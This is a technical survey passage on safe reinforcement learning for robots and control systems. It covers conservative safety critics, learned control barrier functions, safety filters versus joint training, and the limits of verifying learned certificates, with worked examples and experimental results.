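A learner that has to reach unfamiliar states by its own actions gives up some safety to get data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses thresholds on a learned critic to switch between a policy that pursues goals and one that keeps the system safe. On a version of CartPole, setting both thresholds to 70 let the learner reach more states than lower thresholds did, but with catastrophic results for safety during exploration. Lower thresholds led to fewer mistakes. The designer therefore has to choose the thresholds before knowing what the unexplored states are like.

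### Overestimating danger on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that has no model or safe starting controller and can identify a failure state only by entering it. Such a learner must fail at least a few times, and the zero-violation methods described earlier avoid this only by assuming more knowledge. The paper tries to limit the number of failures by making the critic overestimate the danger of actions that are rare in its data.

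Their critic Q_C(x, u) estimates the probability of failure after taking action u in state x, so low values are good. With a threshold ε, the action counts as safe if ε − Q_C(x, u) ≥ 0. The training loss is

α · [average Q_C over stored actions − average Q_C over the actor's actions] + ½ · average (Q_C(x, u) − y)²,

where both averages in the brackets use states from the data. The target y is the usual one-step target, with a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The second part of the loss fits the critic to the targets. The first part raises the estimated danger of what the actor would do and lowers it for what the data already contain.

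For a single state with a table of actions, we can work out the result exactly. Let π(u) be the probability that the actor picks u, and β(u) the share of stored actions equal to u. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q_C(u) = y + α(π(u)/β(u) − 1).

Suppose α = 0.05 and the actor picks a sharp turn half the time and drives straight on the other half, while the stored actions are 5% sharp turns and 95% driving straight on. The actor picks the turn 10 times as often as it appears in the data, so the critic adds 0.45 to the turn's estimated probability of failure. It lowers the estimate for driving straight on by about 0.02. The method can therefore underestimate the risk of a single action, but its average estimate over the actor's choices is never too low as long as the targets are correct.

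The penalty applies only to unfamiliar actions in familiar states. A state absent from the data appears in neither of the formula's two averages, so the critic's value there still depends on extrapolation.

A round of exploration works as follows:

1. The actor proposes an action, and the learner accepts it if Q_C(x, u) ≤ ε. Otherwise the actor proposes another, up to 100 times.
2. If none of the proposals passes, the learner takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.
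3. After a batch of episodes, the learner updates the critic with the loss above and the actor with a method that limits how far the policy can move in one update.
4. It sets ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the allowed probability of failure and F is the failure rate in the last batch.

With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and F = 0.04, the threshold ε is only 0.0006. If the last batch exceeded the allowed failure rate, ε is negative and the learner takes the least dangerous proposal at almost every step. The published algorithm starts with F = χ, so ε = 0. In the first batch, the untrained critic largely determines the learner's actions, so its random initial values influence the data collected.

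The screening can also make the pessimism persist. If the learner carried out every action the actor proposed, β would gradually approach π and the extra estimated danger would fade. But an action that fails the test never enters the data, and the actor may keep proposing it, so the ratio π/β and the estimated danger stay high. The actor's updates may eventually stop it from proposing the action, which ends the disagreement between π and β but leaves untested whether the action was dangerous.

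### How much the failure bound guarantees

Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved an upper limit on failures that holds with high probability after every policy update. If V_C is the new policy's probability of failure, then

V_C ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γA/(1 − γ)².

ζ is the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks with more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger, so more pessimism lowers the limit. δ limits how much the policy may change in one update. A is the largest change in expected failures, at any state, when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses a single action.

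The formula shows why the method needs both pessimism and small policy updates, but the values it gives are rarely informative. With γ = 0.99, A = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a common choice of δ for such updates, the last term alone is about 140, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping that term below 0.1 would require a δ of about five billionths. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the risk than for guaranteeing the safety of a particular robot.

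The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In five simulated navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while performing competitively on the tasks. These experiments date from 2020. More recent work has applied the same kind of pessimism to barriers learned without any exploration.

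### Barriers from recorded data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a barrier B from recordings whose states are labelled safe or unsafe. They aim to keep the system away from both failures and states unlike those in the recordings, where the barrier cannot be trusted. A filter makes these unfamiliar states more likely because it changes the task policy's actions and leads the system along paths the recordings may not contain.

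Most of their loss is the usual one for labelled states, with an added penalty for large changes in B from one step to the next. In some tasks, it also penalises B for allowing recorded actions that led to an unsafe state. The new term works in three steps:

1. From each safe state in the data, sample random actions.
2. Use a dynamics model, trained on the same recordings, to predict where each action leads.
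3. Lower B at the predicted states, most strongly where it is highest.

The term is τ ln Σ exp(B(x'_v)/τ), where x'_v is the state predicted for the random action v. The temperature τ controls how much the downward push concentrates on the highest value. With τ = 0.7 and two predicted states at B = 1 and B = 0, the higher one receives about 81% of the push. The other loss terms hold B up at states in the recordings, so the values mainly fall elsewhere. This makes the filter favor states in the data over states outside it, though the values outside need not fall below zero.

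Tabbara and Sibai compared this conservative barrier with the same network trained without the new term, and with an earlier method called an in-distribution barrier. That method learns a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, and labels a state as unsafe if an action that is improbable under the learned imitation policy leads to it. The table shows averages over several task policies.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
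|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from positions | Episodes with a collision | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Navigation from images | Episodes with a collision | 29.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 34.7% |
| Swimming robot | Cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Hopping robot | Cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

A cost of 1 corresponds to 20 steps per episode above the speed limit, so even with the conservative barrier, the swimming robot exceeded the limit for about 12 steps per episode. In the navigation tasks, the filtered averages include a simple goal-seeking controller that has no unfiltered result. The two imitation-trained policies had no collisions in either task when filtered by the conservative barrier.

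Pessimism made no difference to collisions in the first task, where the state has two variables and 2,000 recordings cover it densely. It helped most with images and with the swimming robot, where the ordinary barrier was worse than no filter. The conservative barrier also interfered less in the image task. The task policies reached their goal in 79% of episodes with the conservative barrier and 60% with the ordinary one, possibly because a system that stays near familiar states gets fewer wrong corrections.

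These averages show what the methods can do after careful tuning. For both robots, Tabbara and Sibai trained three barriers per method, chose the best pessimism settings for each and kept the best checkpoints. They give no formal guarantee. The term also relies on predictions for random actions, which are the ones a dynamics model trained on the recordings may get wrong.

### When pessimism makes a filter less safe

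A natural response to missing data is to label every state outside the dataset as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme version by simulating one step of random actions from every safe state in the recordings and labelling all the resulting states as unsafe. One might expect a filter trained on these labels to reject too much but still be safe.

Instead, the average cost for the swimming robot rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with a medium-sized network and 6.63 with a larger one. For the hopping robot, it rose from 0.74 to 1.02 and 1.90. A random action changes the state only slightly in one step, so many of the states newly labelled unsafe were close or identical to states labelled safe. No smooth function can fit both sets of labels, so the network fits neither well, and its slope, which the filter uses to choose a correction, may point in the wrong direction.

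The in-distribution barrier had the same difficulty in the simple navigation task. Its recordings were close together, so the states it sampled as unfamiliar overlapped with safe states from neighbouring recordings. With the goal-seeking controller, every episode ended in a collision. In the image task, the recordings were further apart, and the barrier did better with the imitation-trained policies.

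The conservative barrier avoids contradictory labels because it lowers values instead of labeling states unsafe. The new term compares B at the predicted states with B at the recorded next state. Training can reduce this difference by lowering B at the predicted states or raising it at the recorded one, but only lowering it makes the barrier more cautious. Tabbara and Sibai therefore prevent the term from changing the recorded state's value. Without this restriction, the average collision rate in the image task rose from 1.3% to 46.7%.

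Very strong caution can also reduce performance without a comparable gain in safety. FISOR learns a reachability value from recordings, then trains a policy inside the estimated safe region. On the swimming robot, it had almost no cost, but its normalised reward was −0.08. A policy that imitated only the safe recordings, combined with the conservative barrier, earned 0.45 with a cost of 0.03.

### Learning the boundary from an expert

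Expert demonstrations contain little information about the boundary, although nobody has to crash a car to collect them. If expert drivers never come closer than 80 m at 20 m/s, their recordings are equally consistent with a true limit of 80 m, 60 m or 40 m.

Some methods prove that a barrier learned from demonstrations is correct by limiting how quickly the barrier can change between data points. Tabbara and Sibai point out that these methods assume the demonstrations cover the whole region in which the system will operate. This is hard to achieve in larger systems, because the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

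Inverse constraint learning uses the task reward to infer constraints from the same demonstrations. The learner trains a policy on the reward alone and looks for states that this policy visits but the experts avoid. If arriving quickly earns reward but the experts slow down early, the method infers that a constraint made them slow down. It adds the constraint, retrains the policy and repeats the comparison. The inferred constraint can then supply the safe and unsafe labels for training a barrier.

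Comparing the states that experts visit with those that a reward-seeking policy visits distinguishes states the experts avoided from states they had no reason to visit. The comparison gives no label to states that neither visits. Experts avoid irrecoverable states as well as failures, so the inferred unsafe region should contain both, as a barrier requires. However, the result depends on the experts' vehicle and habits. If the experts brake gently, the inferred safe set is too small for a driver willing to brake hard. If the same set is used for a car with weaker brakes, it can be too large.

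The amount of missing data grows when a certificate takes actions as inputs. A state-action CBF assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a filter allows the action if the number is zero or above. One way to build such a function from an ordinary barrier h is

B(x, u) = h(f(x, u)) − (1 − α)h(x),

which is zero or above exactly when the action satisfies the one-step condition. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, use this type of certificate to reduce the computation needed while the system runs. *From Learning to Safety* (2025) presents three ways to learn one directly from data, so that the filter needs no predictive model, and any model-free learning algorithm can update it.

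Using the advantage function at run time makes the training data more important. A thousand visits to a state are of little use to the filter if the controller took the same action each time, as an expert usually does.

The size of the set also depends on which controller acts after the tested action. Suppose an action counts as safe if an expert who takes over at the next step can still avoid failure, and the expert brakes at only half strength. At 20 m/s, the car can then safely coast for one more step only if it is at least 82 m from the wall. If it brakes fully for that step instead, 78 m is enough. Reinforcement learning can assume the best action at every later step, not just the first, and if it finds those actions, coasting is safe from 42 m. An expert-based certificate is therefore likely to cover a smaller set than one from successful reinforcement learning, even with perfect data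 about the expert. It may still be the better choice if the learner has too little data to tell which untested actions are safe.

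## A separate safety filter or one policy for both aims

A certified set that is too small worsens task performance only if the best safe behaviour would have used the missing states. Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, may not drive any faster, and has to stop at the wall as quickly as possible. With the maximal safe set, it coasts for 60 m and then brakes fully, taking 7 seconds in total. With the set for half-strength braking, it has to start braking 80 m from the wall and takes 9 seconds. Task training cannot recover those two seconds while a filter enforces the smaller set. If the car only had to drive along a line 100 m from the wall, the smaller set would not affect its performance.

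Researchers disagree about how to avoid this drawback. Some learn the largest certificate they can, without regard to the task, and use it as a filter. Others train a single policy for both safety and task performance, so the safe set can grow where the task requires it.

### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* challenges the common view that filters necessarily reduce performance. A filter φ turns each proposed action u into an executed action φ(x, u). The paper calls a filter perfect if it meets two conditions at every state in the maximal safe set:

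- φ(x, u) always keeps the system in the maximal safe set.
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u itself would keep the system there.

During training, the filter acts as part of the environment, so the policy needs no information about it. The policy proposes an action, the robot executes the filtered version, and the reward depends on what the robot did.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the maximal safe set and that rewards are bounded. It has three parts. The system never leaves the safe set during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best safe policy for the original problem.

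The proof of the last part is short:

1. By the first condition, the robot only ever executes safe actions.
2. By the second, it can execute every safe action, because the policy only has to propose it. The executed actions are therefore exactly the safe ones.
3. Choosing the best proposal is then the same as choosing the best safe action, so the filtered problem and the original one have the same Bellman equation.
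4. The discounted equation has only one solution, so both problems have the same best return.

Line 2 doesn't hold for a conservative filter, because the filter replaces some safe actions with others. It then follows only that the learner can find the best policy among those the filter allows, such as the 9-second stop. Line 1 doesn't hold for an optimistic filter, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

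A filter that intervenes gradually is not perfect, even with an exact safety value function. In the earlier example, the CBF filter was already braking at half strength 50 m from the wall, although coasting for another step would have been safe. The second condition holds in general only for α = 1, which lets the car use its whole margin at once. The theorem is therefore an argument for abrupt filters, but with the learned critics of Oh and colleagues, a gradual filter was much safer than a switching one. A designer with an imperfect critic may have to give up some performance for safety.

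### What the filter experiments measured

The 2025 experiments used a simulated two-wheeled robot. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The researchers first trained a safety critic and a fallback policy, then trained the task policy with soft actor-critic while one of two filters screened its actions. One filter checked the safety critic's value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot stopped without a failure.

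Only the simulating filter prevented every violation. Neither filter reduced the final return below that of the baselines, soft actor-critic without a filter and constrained policy optimization. In Goal, the two filters led to nearly identical returns. In Circle, the simulating filter led to a significantly higher return than the critic-based filter or unfiltered training, and the policy also learned faster. The researchers suggest that the filter removed many unproductive trials, because high speed along the circle often leads to the wall.

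These results show that an imperfect filter need not hurt performance, but the best safe return was not computed, so we don't know how close the policies came to it. The simulating filter certifies only states from which the learned fallback can stop within 100 steps, so its safe set could be much smaller than the maximal one without affecting performance on these two tasks.

The filter also needed considerable training. Its safety policy trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the task policy in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The violation counts cover only task training. For the critic-based filter, the researchers also tried several intervention thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and safety.

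### One policy under a safety constraint

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a single policy to earn reward and avoid failure. Let R^π(x) be the policy's expected return from state x, and V^π(x) its safety value. The method looks for the policy with the highest average return for which V^π(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state from which safety is possible. To find it, the learner tries to maximise the average over starting states of

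R^π(x) + λ(x) V^π(x),

where λ(x) ≥ 0 is a multiplier that sets how much safety counts at state x. Neural networks represent the two critics, the policy and the multiplier, and they learn at three different speeds:

1. The critics for return and safety learn fastest, so they can keep up with the changing policy.
2. The actor learns more slowly and tries to raise the weighted sum.
3. The multiplier learns slowest. It rises where V^π is negative and falls towards zero where V^π is positive.

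At an irrecoverable state, V^π remains negative under every policy, so the multiplier rises to an upper limit set by the designer. The return then has little effect on the actor's training at that state, and the objective is essentially to minimize the worst violation. The method therefore doesn't require the maximal safe set in advance.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that training converges to a locally optimal policy if the learning rates decrease suitably. It also proves that any policy that meets the constraint has the maximal safe set, provided the starting states include that set. The second result follows directly from the constraint, which requires the policy to be safe from every starting state where safety is possible.

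This guarantee depends on which starting states the designer chooses. If every training episode starts at least 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a policy that brakes at half strength meets the constraint at every start, and the constraint provides no incentive to enlarge the safe set. Whether the set grows then depends on the task. A reward for reaching the wall quickly would favour later and harder braking, whereas a reward for a smooth ride might not. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues describe obtaining the largest safe set as the main challenge in solving this constrained problem.

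### Are hand-made certificates needlessly small?

The 2022 paper also argues that hand-designed CBFs and safety indexes, whose formulas are chosen in advance, produce small or inaccurate safe sets and so worsen task performance. Its first test used a point mass that had to keep its position and speed within 5 units of zero, with acceleration limited to 0.5. The learned safe set closely matched the maximal safe set computed by a numerical solver. A planning controller with a CBF constraint had a smaller safe set.

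In the second test, a simulated quadrotor with six state variables had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. The jointly trained policy learned to avoid all violations and followed the circle closely within that range. The policy with a CBF constraint also avoided violations, but it moved only horizontally. Its barrier classified every altitude as unsafe at vertical speeds of 1 and −1.

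The formula may explain this result. A barrier based on altitude limits the speed towards each boundary to μ times the remaining distance, and the designers chose μ between 0 and 1. Since the permitted range is only 1 unit high, a vertical speed of 1 would break this limit at every altitude in the range. A larger μ or a barrier that accounted for braking ability might have allowed the quadrotor to follow the circle.

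The experiments therefore support criticism of poorly chosen CBF formulas but not of CBFs in general, since the safety value function is itself a CBF with the largest possible safe set. On robot navigation tasks with up to 112 sensor readings, joint training also had the best safety record and comparable or better returns. However, it had more violations early in training because the policy explored the edge of its safe set instead of staying well inside.

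### Starting outside the safe set

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) points out that the worst margin can be a poor objective outside the safe set. Suppose a vehicle cannot avoid breaking a speed limit. One policy exceeds the limit by 5 km/h for a single step and then obeys it, while another exceeds it by 4 km/h forever. The worst margins are −5 and −4, so the safety value favours the second policy. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sums of the violations are 5 and 400, so minimising the sum favours the first.

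Their method, RESPO, therefore uses the discounted sum of violations, C^π(x), instead of the worst margin. For deterministic systems, they proved that if some policy can return to the safe set, the optimal policy under their objective will also return, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1. This is useful for violations the system can survive, such as speeding, but not after a car has crashed.

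RESPO also handles random dynamics, where a state may have some risk of failure under every policy. A separate network p(x) estimates the probability that the system will fail, and the actor tries to maximise

(1 − p)(R^π − λC^π) − pC^π.

The actor balances return against violations when p is 0 and only reduces violations when p is 1. The one-step target for p is 1 at a failure and γp(x') elsewhere. In a deterministic system, this gives γᴺ for a failure N steps away, the same quantity that feasible policy iteration uses. At γ = 0.99, an inevitable failure 69 steps away gets a probability of only about one half, so the actor may still pursue reward in an irrecoverable state.

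The paper proves convergence to a locally optimal policy in finite problems, using four learning speeds. The critics learn fastest, followed by the actor, then the failure estimate p, then the multiplier.

In one experiment, the final policy was overly cautious and earned little reward when p learned too quickly or too slowly. If p learned too quickly, it reflected the risk under the current policy, which might be much higher than necessary. If it learned too slowly, the multiplier could become very large before p caught up. A poor early policy can therefore have a lasting effect on joint training, even though the policy and the failure estimate both keep changing.

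In the main 2023 experiments, which included tasks with up to 76 observations, RESPO had the best overall balance between reward and violations. On a task where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding obstacles, reachability-constrained learning earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues kept the failure estimate but replaced the sum of violations with the worst margin, total violations rose sharply. A simpler method, which constrained the sum to zero without a failure estimate, had few violations but earned almost no reward.

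### Capping the return with a safety value

Rao and colleagues combine the two aims inside a single critic instead of adding them together in the actor's objective. Without disturbances, and with the scale of the margin written out, their joint value is

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(x) } + γ min{ r + max over u' of Q(x', u'), K Y(x, u) }.

Here r is the reward, Y is the safety value of taking action u and then following the current policy, and K is a positive number chosen by the designer. The policy takes the action with the highest Q. The safety value caps the joint value, so an action that leads to failure cannot get a high joint value, however much reward it earns.

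For example, suppose K = 1,000, γ is close to 1, and an action would earn a return of 500. The table shows how the cap affects its joint value.

| Lowest margin after the action | Cap | Approximate joint value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
| −0.5 | −500 | −500 |

The action in the second row is safe, but the learner undervalues it because the cap is below its return. If K is too small, the policy therefore stays further from failures than necessary. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a K of at least 101/δ provably prevents this, where δ is the lowest safety value that any of the safe policies has at any state in the maximal safe set. If δ = 0.01, this bound is 10,100. In the car example, a parked car that just touches the wall is safe with a safety value of exactly 0, so no finite K meets the condition. In such cases, the remaining loss of return can shrink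 towards zero as K grows.

Training is difficult because the two critics depend on each other. For a fixed policy, the safety update is a contraction, and so is the joint update for a fixed safety critic. But a small change in Q can make the policy switch to a different action, which can change Y abruptly. The method therefore updates the safety critic faster than the joint critic, so that Y has time to adjust to each policy.

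Rao's team first tested the method on a point mass with 60,379 discrete states, where they could compute every value without a neural network. The mass had to stay within 1 unit of the origin, but its reward was highest 1.2 units from the origin. The table shows how much return each method lost compared with the best safe policy. None of the methods led to a failure.

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
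|---|---|---|
| Switching filter added to an unconstrained policy | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Filter that picks the safe action closest to the unconstrained one | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

The joint method was optimal at the largest K, but at half that value it did worse on average than either filter. Both filters lost return because the unconstrained critic estimates each action's value as if the mass could later leave the safe set. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which requires the policy to train with the filter in place. The best safe policy in this test came from solving the task with only safe actions available. Training with a perfect filter poses the same problem, so it could also reduce the loss to zero.

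For larger systems, the team used a version of soft actor-critic and a trained adversary that pushed the robot. They ran 1,500 test episodes on each of 11 tasks, using policies from five training seeds. The table shows five of these tasks, with violations averaged per episode.

| Task | Return, joint policy | Return, switching filter | Violations, joint policy | Violations, switching filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
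| Hopper | 3,267 | 1,170 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 973 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 2,238 | 1,152 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker with speed limit | 2,057 | 576 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The joint policy earned a higher return than the filtered policy on 10 of the 11 tasks, and its violation rate never exceeded 0.03. However, the paper describes the filter as correcting a task policy that ignores safety, so much of the difference may come from adding the filter too late. The results also depended on tuning K separately for each robot, with values from 200 to 1,200. Higher values generally raised the return, but very high ones made the walker's training unstable.

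### Whether the joint method forgets its start

The safety critic evaluates the current policy, so throughout training its certified set lies inside the maximal safe set, apart from errors in the critic. For an inverted pendulum whose reward favoured moving to the right, plots show the certified set growing first in that direction and later approaching the maximal set. The task can therefore determine which safe states the learner certifies first. If training stops early, the set may be large enough for that task but too small for another.

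Rao and colleagues prove two convergence results for finite problems, but neither removes the dependence on where learning starts. The first concerns joint critics that give every safe action a value of at least 0 and every action that could leave the maximal safe set a value of −κ or less, where κ is positive. If the learner's initial values all differ from such a critic's by less than κ/2, the learner approaches that critic at an exponential rate. But with these initial values, safe actions are already above −κ/2 and unsafe ones below it, so the initial policy already chooses a safe action at every state in the maximal safe set.

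The theorem therefore shows that a learner with a completely safe policy can stay completely safe while improving at the task, but not that a learner with random weights, or one that brakes at half strength, will find such a policy. The second result, convergence to the best safe return, assumes that training ends up in the same neighbourhood.

Another assumption is that the safety critic gives a clearly negative value to every action that could leave the maximal safe set. Discounting can break this assumption by giving distant failures positive values. In the neural experiments, the safety critic's discount factor rose from 0.85 to only 0.99, so this could still happen. The safety critic's learning rate was also only twice the joint critic's, whereas the theory requires the ratio to grow without limit.

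The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Returns varied fairly little between the five seeds on most tasks, which suggests random starting weights were not a major problem. But none of the runs started from a deliberately poor policy, and runs with similar returns may still have learned different safe sets.

### A separate critic trained with the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines elements of both approaches by keeping a separate safety critic and filter while training the policy to need fewer corrections. The method is for walking robots, which may fall several steps after a bad foot placement.

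The critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The learner labels each recorded state as safe if no fall occurs within that time, and gives less weight to unsafe labels when the fall comes later. An extra training term resembles the one-step CBF condition. The filter averages the most pessimistic predictions from several critics with different starting weights.

The filter then approximates the effect of a small change in the action by a straight line. Let a be the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. If the proposed action u₀ falls short of the safety condition by s > 0, the filter executes

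u = u₀ + s a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ_s),

where σ measures the disagreement between the critics and λ_s is a penalty for leaving part of the shortfall uncorrected. For a single control with a = 2 and s = 1, the correction is 0.5 if the critics agree. If σ²/λ_s = 4, it falls to 0.25. The filter therefore corrects less when the critics disagree about a state, even though such states may be the most dangerous. The pessimistic average can offset this by increasing s.

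Because the correction is a simple formula, training can pass gradients through it. The actor's loss includes the squared difference between its proposed action and the filtered one. This trains the actor to propose actions that need little correction.

In simulation, the researchers trained a policy for a four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with noisy actions and external pushes. It succeeded more often than a standard policy or one with a neural CBF filter, and its advantage over the standard policy was greatest when action noise was frequent. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best overall results. With 50 steps, the critic tended to be too conservative under unfamiliar conditions, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate.

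Because the horizon is only half a second, a state can count as safe even if the robot will inevitably fall a second later. The stored labels can also make the critic too cautious. They record what happened under the policy at the time, and Ju and colleagues keep replaying old failures so that the critic does not forget them. If an early policy fell from a state where a later one could recover, the old label may still mark that state as unsafe. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

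### Objections to filters and to joint training

One objection to filters is that switching filters cause the jerky motion described earlier when the task policy ignores safety. Training behind the filter can reduce this, because the policy learns from the results of the filter's corrections. If the reward penalizes sudden changes in the executed action, training encourages the policy to slow down before the filter intervenes. Without such a penalty, a jerky policy can still be optimal under the theorem.

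Another objection is action aliasing, in which a filter turns different proposed actions into the same executed one. When the car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a perfect filter replaces every proposal with full braking. All proposals lead to the same reward and next state, so an exact critic gives them the same value. Its gradient with respect to the proposed action is zero, so the actor cannot learn to propose full braking itself. This does not affect the theorem, since the executed action is still correct, but it can slow training. It also leaves the policy unsafe if someone later removes the filter. The extra loss used by Ju's team addresses this by giving the actor a gradient towards the filtered action.

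In joint training, the problem is instead that the gradients can conflict. Near the boundary, the reward gradient may push the actor to brake less while the safety critic's gradient pushes it to brake more. If added, the two gradients can cancel out or make training unstable, depending on the multiplier. Rao's method avoids adding them because the cap determines which objective sets the joint value at each state. However, performance then depends on K, and the cap moves whenever the policy changes.

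A moving safe set also makes the critic harder to train. As the policy changes, a certificate that was correct for an earlier version may label unsafe states safe or safe states unsafe. A separate filter's certificate stays fixed while the task policy trains, and engineers can reuse it for other tasks as long as the robot and the failure set stay the same. They can also check it before the task policy first acts, whereas the joint methods here do not guarantee safety during training.

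The choice depends mainly on whether a large certificate is available before task training. If it is, training with the filter in place has stronger theoretical support and is preferable when failures during training have serious consequences. If the only available certificate is very small, joint training in a simulator may perform better because it can extend the safe set in the directions the task requires. The most useful comparison would give both approaches the same safety critic and train the filtered policy with its filter in place, but none of these papers reports such a test on a large system.

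## How far a learned certificate can be trusted

A trained network usually meets a certificate's conditions for most of the states in its training data, but a proof requires them to hold everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether the weaker result is enough. So and colleagues insist on verifying the trained network before claiming a guarantee. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, tested a learned filter on a system that breaks their theory's assumptions, and they take the filter's strong performance as a sign that the assumptions hold well enough in practice. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* argues that policies that do well in tests can still fail catastrophically in use.

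### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a critic for the car in front of the wall is exact everywhere except in a strip half a metre deep just outside the maximal safe set, where it overestimates the safety value by 1 m. Over speeds of 0–20 m/s and distances of 0–100 m, the strip contains about 0.5% of the states, and the average error is about 5 mm.

A car that approaches at 20 m/s moves 2 m per step, so it lands in the half-metre strip on one approach in four. The filter accepts that state and brakes too late, so the car hits the wall at up to 2.2 m/s. An error in 0.5% of the states therefore causes a crash in 25% of the approaches. The average weights all states equally, whereas a task policy that keeps driving towards the wall takes the car to the boundary on every approach.

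### What random tests can show

Test runs from random starting states give an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

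Testing single states supports a weaker claim. If 1,000 sampled states all meet the one-step condition, up to 0.3% of states may still violate it. A run through 500 states drawn in the same way could then have a 78% chance of including a violation.

A controller can also pass every test episode without any certificate. In the lane-keeping experiments of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, soft actor-critic with a high penalty for violations stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes, whereas one of the methods designed to be provably safe failed in 2.2%. On a harder quadrotor task, soft actor-critic with a high penalty failed in about 0.1% of episodes.

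Conformal prediction turns such tests into a correction for the critic's errors. *CrossSafe* names it as a way to obtain probabilistic guarantees for learned filters. A simple version works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random starting states and run the safe policy from each.
2. Subtract the lowest margin in each run from the critic's prediction, which gives the amount by which the critic was too optimistic.
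3. Let q be the tenth-largest of these amounts.
4. Accept a starting state only if the critic's value is at least q.

A new random start is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its error exceeds q with probability at most 1%. The chance that a random start passes the test and then fails is also at most 1%. But if the filter accepts only one start in ten, up to 10% of the accepted starts could fail. The 1% limit also applies only to states drawn the same way as the test states, and a task policy that pushes the system towards the boundary visits different ones.

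### Requiring a safety margin

A limit on the critic's error that holds at every state would give a much stronger guarantee. Suppose the car's critic is never wrong by more than 2 m, and the filter requires a learned value of at least 2 m instead of 0. Every accepted state then has a true safety value of at least 0, but the filter may also reject states with true values of up to 4 m. The table shows the worst case for three error limits, using the same range of speeds and distances as above.

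| Largest error = required value | Distance that may be needed at 5 m/s | Distance that may be needed at 20 m/s | Share of maximal safe set kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic | 2.5 m | 40 m | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 3.5 m | 41 m | 98.8% |
| 2 m | 6.5 m | 44 m | 95.4% |
| 10 m | 22.5 m | 60 m | 76.9% |

The loss is greatest where space is tight. A small robot in a corridor 1 m wide is never more than 0.5 m from a wall. If its critic can be wrong by 0.3 m, a filter that requires a value of at least 0.3 m may reject every position in the corridor.

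The guarantee also needs a fallback policy that keeps the system safe starting from any accepted state. The largest error is usually unknown, so designers tend to choose the required value by hand. A value chosen this way makes failures less likely but doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### Checking every piece of a ReLU network

If the equations of motion are known, a computer can check the conditions at all states instead of a sample. Exact methods exist for networks of ReLU units, which output max{0, z} for an input z. Such a network divides the state space into regions where no unit switches on or off, and the barrier is a linear function of the state within each region. In continuous time, a system can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, so the computer only has to check the regions that the boundary passes through.

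Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show that checking the slope inside each region can miss a leak. Their example has two state variables and one control u, which can take any value:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so its safe set is a diamond with corners 1 from the origin. On each of the four sides, some control input u keeps h from falling. Just to the right of the top corner, u has to be about −5 or less, and just to the left it has to be about 5 or more. At the corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the controller does, so the system leaves the diamond. A random sample of boundary states would almost certainly miss this failure, because every boundary state except the corners has a u that keeps h from falling.

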